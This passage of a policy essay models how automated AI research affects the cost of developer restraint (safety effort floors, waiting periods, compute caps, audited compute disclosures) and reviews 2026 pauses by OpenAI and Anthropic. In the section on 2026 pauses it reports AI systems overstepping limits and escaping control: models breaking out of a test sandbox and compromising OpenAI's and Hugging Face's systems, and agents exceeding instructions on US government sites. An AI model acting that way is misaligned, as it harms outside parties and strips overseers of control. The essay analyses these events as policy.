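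The loss from diverting labor has still risen. If software was improving tenfold a year before the acceleration and now improves 1.9 times as fast, a six-day lead makes a developer's software about 7.5 percent better than its rival's, up from 4 percent. The gap could be about 11 percent if growth in computing power supplied half of the earlier progress and has not sped up, because software must then be improving 2.8 times as fast as before.

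Developers may not stay on the flat part of the curve for long. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76 percent in May 2026. In Tadepalli's model, a developer that starts at 62 percent automation would reach about 94 percent, where the curve is steep, in roughly nine months. The plausible range is 81 to 97 percent.

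### Bottlenecks so far

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, according to Lorica. However, several bottlenecks are already slowing that acceleration.

People can't review code as fast as AI writes it. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code altogether once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and many of its staff think it roughly is already. Engineers would then mostly review code. Kwa points out that researchers may stop reading the code when there is too much of it, which would let it become even more bloated. Storage is also under strain. Developers made about a billion commits on GitHub in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

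A safety effort floor could make this bottleneck worse for capabilities teams if it moved experienced reviewers to safety work.

People are also still needed to choose problems. Models appear to be worse than good researchers at deciding what is worth doing, based on Epoch AI's results and the 20 percent figure from Anthropic's research sessions. Anthropic responds that breakthroughs are rare, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, a few people with good judgment could direct a very large number of agents. They would have to choose well, because Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas than they can pursue.

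This answer makes computing power more important. Anthropic says that large-scale research depends mostly on how fast a company can run experiments and how many it can run at once. The one measure where Epoch AI found no acceleration may reflect the same dependence. That test gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such conditions, and it has limited data from before the recent speedup. But models that improve mainly by trying many things would also do worse when attempts are limited.

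For now, more chips are relieving the shortage. Kwa puts the growth in computing power at threefold a year, which under Greenblatt's rule is enough alone to multiply research effort by about 1.6 each year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years and AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a doubling.

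## How much restraint have developers shown, and what does it cost them?

Developers' conduct so far doesn't fit the idea that automation makes restraint harder to sustain. If it does, they should have shown less restraint as AI took over more of their research. But the pledge that most resembled a safety effort floor failed in 2024, when AI did very little of the research, and most of the pauses and delays came in the second half of 2026, when AI was doing far more.

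### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

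Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have been weaker than a floor, which is set as a share of current research effort. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company's spending on computing power was growing about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, the pledged computing power would have been about 5 percent of the company's total after one year, 1.5 percent after two and 0.4 percent after three.

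No rival had promised anything in return, and no outside auditor checked the numbers. The safety team competed for chips inside its own company and lost. A safety effort floor without auditors could fail the same way long before the automation threshold.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

| Date | Developer | Step | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Announces a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning | A security incident and a possibly dangerous new model |
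| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained internet access |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of its safety standard |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Announces a pretraining delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day waiting period | A higher standard of safety; no incident |

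OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents. During a cybersecurity test in the summer, its models broke out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that by August 7 the company was already slowing work on Astra for that reason. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, added that it shifted resources toward safety.

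OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to the dates in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The company said it expected to have to pause again. Two days later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

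Anthropic showed restraint without an incident prompting it. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and limited internal use of one model until it had done more tests. It won't use a new frontier model in capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it.

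The staff transfers are the closest of these steps to a floor, because they move research labor from capabilities to safety. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If the transferred staff had supplied a tenth of Anthropic's capabilities labor, and λ is 0.6, the company would lose nearly two days of progress a month. That is not much less than the AI Futures Project's estimate of the total progress lost to the six-week delay, and it would recur every month.

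### Why these steps don't test a floor

Developers took all of these steps unilaterally, without having promised a rival to do so, so refusing would not have been defection. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop training models that were breaking into other people's computers. Complying with a floor is harder, because a developer must keep paying for safety research when nothing has gone wrong and a rival might be cheating.

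Anthropic's delay comes closer because no incident forced it. But it was public and temporary, and it came soon after OpenAI had also lost time. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks OpenAI lost about as much time to its own safety problems, so Anthropic may have lost little time relative to its closest rival.

Developers have said more about joint restraint than they have done. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if others verifiably did. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei, several Anthropic co-founders and Jain signed an open letter asking for the means to slow AI development. In the autumn,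 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backed collective action among companies and promised that concrete proposals for slowing development would come soon.

Companies could make these statements in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it trusted the others to, or in a prisoner's dilemma, where each has good reason to make them because it gains if its rivals slow down. Only their behavior under an actual agreement could show which situation they are in.

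The rise in restraint during 2026 is still some evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which automation raises the gain from racing and nothing else changes. The danger became more visible at the same time. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that companies may need to slow down as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Public pressure also grew, and more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The theory could still be right about the last stretch before the threshold, which no developer has reached.

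### What the market charged

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies acknowledge the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Less than two weeks earlier, its stock market debut had raised $81 billion, which Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes as a record.

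One morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors may have been reacting to rumors that had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The delay also didn't take any products off the market.

OpenAI may also have lost less from its training pauses than it seemed, because it could use some of the freed chips to serve customers. In September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

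### Modeled delays

Lifland estimates how much several kinds of restraint would delay two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
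| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei proposes that length for legislation but would apply it only to significantly more capable models, which should slow progress less.

Anthropic's six-week delay sets the company back only 2 to 3 days by comparison. A 14-day rule kept up throughout the period therefore has several times the effect of that single delay, even though the delay is three times as long.

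### Why a waiting period costs more than a late training run

Research continues while a training run is delayed. Suppose Anthropic's delayed run would have taken 90 days. If software improves tenfold a year, it becomes about 30 percent more efficient in six weeks, so a run that starts six weeks late can reach the same result in 69 days, recovering half of the delay. If the company's computing power also doubles every six months, the run takes about 59 days and the new model is 11 days late.

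Dangerous capabilities may be delayed even less than the new model, because the company can keep improving the models it already has. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wonders whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. That is more pessimistic than the AI Futures Project's figure, though delaying a model is not the same as delaying a dangerous capability.

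Delaying only the training run also lets unused improvements pile up. Lifland warns that these improvements could cause a burst of progress once training resumes, and that China could steal them in the meantime.

A waiting period slows the research itself, because AI researchers have to work with an older model. If AI does all the research and the wait is w days, research labor depends on the software of w days ago:

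dA/dt = θ · A(t)^φ · A(t−w)^λ

With φ at 0 and λ at 1, software without a waiting period would grow at a steady rate, v. With one, the growth rate g satisfies

g = v · e^(−g·w)

A model of a given age falls further behind when software improves faster. The table shows the days of full-speed progress lost in a 30-day month, assuming software improves tenfold a year at today's speed.

| Rule | Today's speed | 5 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
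|---|---|---|---|
| 20% floor | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 14-day wait | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 60-day wait | 7 | 17 | 21 |
| 90-day wait | 10 | 19 | 23 |

The first column overstates what developers now lose by waiting, because people still do much of the research and a waiting period doesn't slow them directly. The figures in the other columns would also be lower if a shortage of experiments were holding back research, since better AI researchers would then add less.

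The interruption also recurs with every model, so the delays compound. Each late model postpones the research that would have produced the next one. If only one training run is late, this happens once, and the company can recover much of the lost time.

### Terms that might keep temptation down

Today, a 14-day waiting period is less tempting to break than a 20 percent safety effort floor, but it becomes more tempting once research runs more than about three times as fast. At ten times today's speed, a developer that secretly ignored the wait would gain 12 days of progress a month. A waiting period therefore restrains developers most near the threshold, when it is also hardest to sustain.

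Developers could shorten the wait as progress speeds up. At ten times today's speed, they would lose the same two days a month with a wait of about a day and a half as they do now with 14 days. But that would give testers very little time to study a new model unless AI speeds up the testing too.

A 15 percent cap on capabilities compute would delay progress much more, but it is far more tempting to break than a floor. A floor also produces safety research in return for the delay, while a waiting period provides only time, unless the company uses that time to study the new model.

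Companies have more reason to accept terms that treat the leader and the runner-up alike if they agree on a share early, before they know who will be ahead at the threshold. An early agreement also lets auditors practice while cheating gains a company only a few days. But it doesn't remove the later temptation to cheat, so the parties would still need penalties that remain effective near the threshold.

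The terms also have to specify when a restriction applies. Lifland distinguishes unconditional limits, such as a constant cap, from conditional ones that apply only if a model fails a risk assessment or crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* favors a conditional rule under which a company would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Conditional rules avoid slowing safe work, but a developer that wants to move faster can judge its own evidence generously instead of openly breaking the rule, and its rivals may not be able to tell a generous judgment from a fair one.

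In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose a conditional rule that removes some of this temptation. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Under such a rule, OpenAI's rivals would have stopped similar work during its 11-day pause. A company would fall less far behind after finding a danger in its own model, so it would have less reason to avoid looking.

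### Verified compute disclosures

All of these terms depend on detecting violations. Lifland argues that nearly every such rule needs verified compute disclosures (audited reports of chip use) like those Larsen and Dean propose.

A waiting period before a model can be used for research is simpler to write than a safety effort floor, but probably no easier to check. Even though the rule doesn't mention computing power, auditors have to confirm that nobody is using the restricted model for research on the chips they can see, and that the developer has no other chips. They also have to distinguish internal research from customers' use of the same model.

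No audit would be exact, and Dean and Larsen estimate an error of about 6 percent. The next table treats this as 6 percentage points of all computing power and assumes that a company secretly devotes that share to capabilities. It uses their example company and the AI Futures Project's exponent of 0.78. The last column gives the largest lead the company could build up if everyone's computing power doubles every six months.

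| Rule | Capabilities compute allowed | With 6 hidden points | Days gained on a complying rival per month | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% floor | 54.4 | 60.4 | 2.5 | 28 days |
| 15% cap | 15 | 21 | 9 | 89 days |
| 10% cap | 10 | 16 | 13 | 124 days |

The same audit error yields more than three times as much under a 15 percent cap as under the floor, because six points are a much larger proportional increase on 15 than on 54.4. With Gan's square-root rule, the monthly gains fall to 1.6, 5.5 and 8 days, but the cap is still far more sensitive to audit error, so stricter limits on capabilities require more accurate audits.

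A gain of two and a half days a month under the floor seems small enough for an agreement to survive, at least at today's speed. Safety could suffer more. If every company used the full margin of error, none would gain on the others, but the example company's safety research would fall from 13.6 points to 7.6. With a floor set at 20 percent, the real share would then be about 11 percent. The parties could allow for this by setting the floor somewhat higher than the share they want.

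Faster audits help only if they remain accurate. A company could find a hidden project in a week and still miss a steady 6 percent for years. Growth in computing power would then limit the damage more than the auditors would.

### Would restraint at home help China?

President Trump made this objection in September. Condon quotes him as saying the United States won't be "putting on brakes" because it leads China by a lot and intends to keep its lead.

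*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes and endorses Amodei's answer that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei asks Congress to pass three bills to help slow China down, including one on chip security. He also wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. The two governments have made a small start, with an agreement to share information about AI dangers and a hotline for reporting incidents.

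The modeled delays suggest that the objection is weak against the steps companies have taken and much stronger against the rules that would do more. The modeled delay from the companies' steps is two or three days, about 1 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days could cause 3.5 to 5 months of delay by the second milestone, or about 30 to 80 percent of such a lead. China would gain less than that if part of its progress comes from stealing or copying American research, because slower American research would leave it less to copy.

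Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and America isn't that far ahead, so it needs an international agreement. The AI Futures Project proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

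That plan risks the lead, since nobody knows how China would respond. But waiting to negotiate is risky too. If research speeds up tenfold, a six-month lead will equal five years of progress at today's pace, and the country behind may be less willing to accept terms that preserve that lead.

### Are the delays too short to matter?

Lifland thinks safety requires years, and doesn't dispute that a delay of two weeks or even two months sounds trivial in comparison. Lifland calls the 60-to-90-day rule "a good first step" but thinks the delay should be longer, and considers the 14-day version useful partly because it lets a company practice.

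The value of a short delay also depends on when it comes. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even when AI does most or all of the alignment work, developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast, two extra weeks near the threshold would allow about as much safety research as 20 weeks now. The multiplier would be smaller for safety tests that take a fixed number of days and for work that people have to check.

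Short delays are also easier to agree on. A longer waiting period would give researchers more time, but it would also give every developer more reason to cheat. A company could get more testing done without a longer wait, for example by having its full safety team and a large share of its chips ready to test a new model on the first day.
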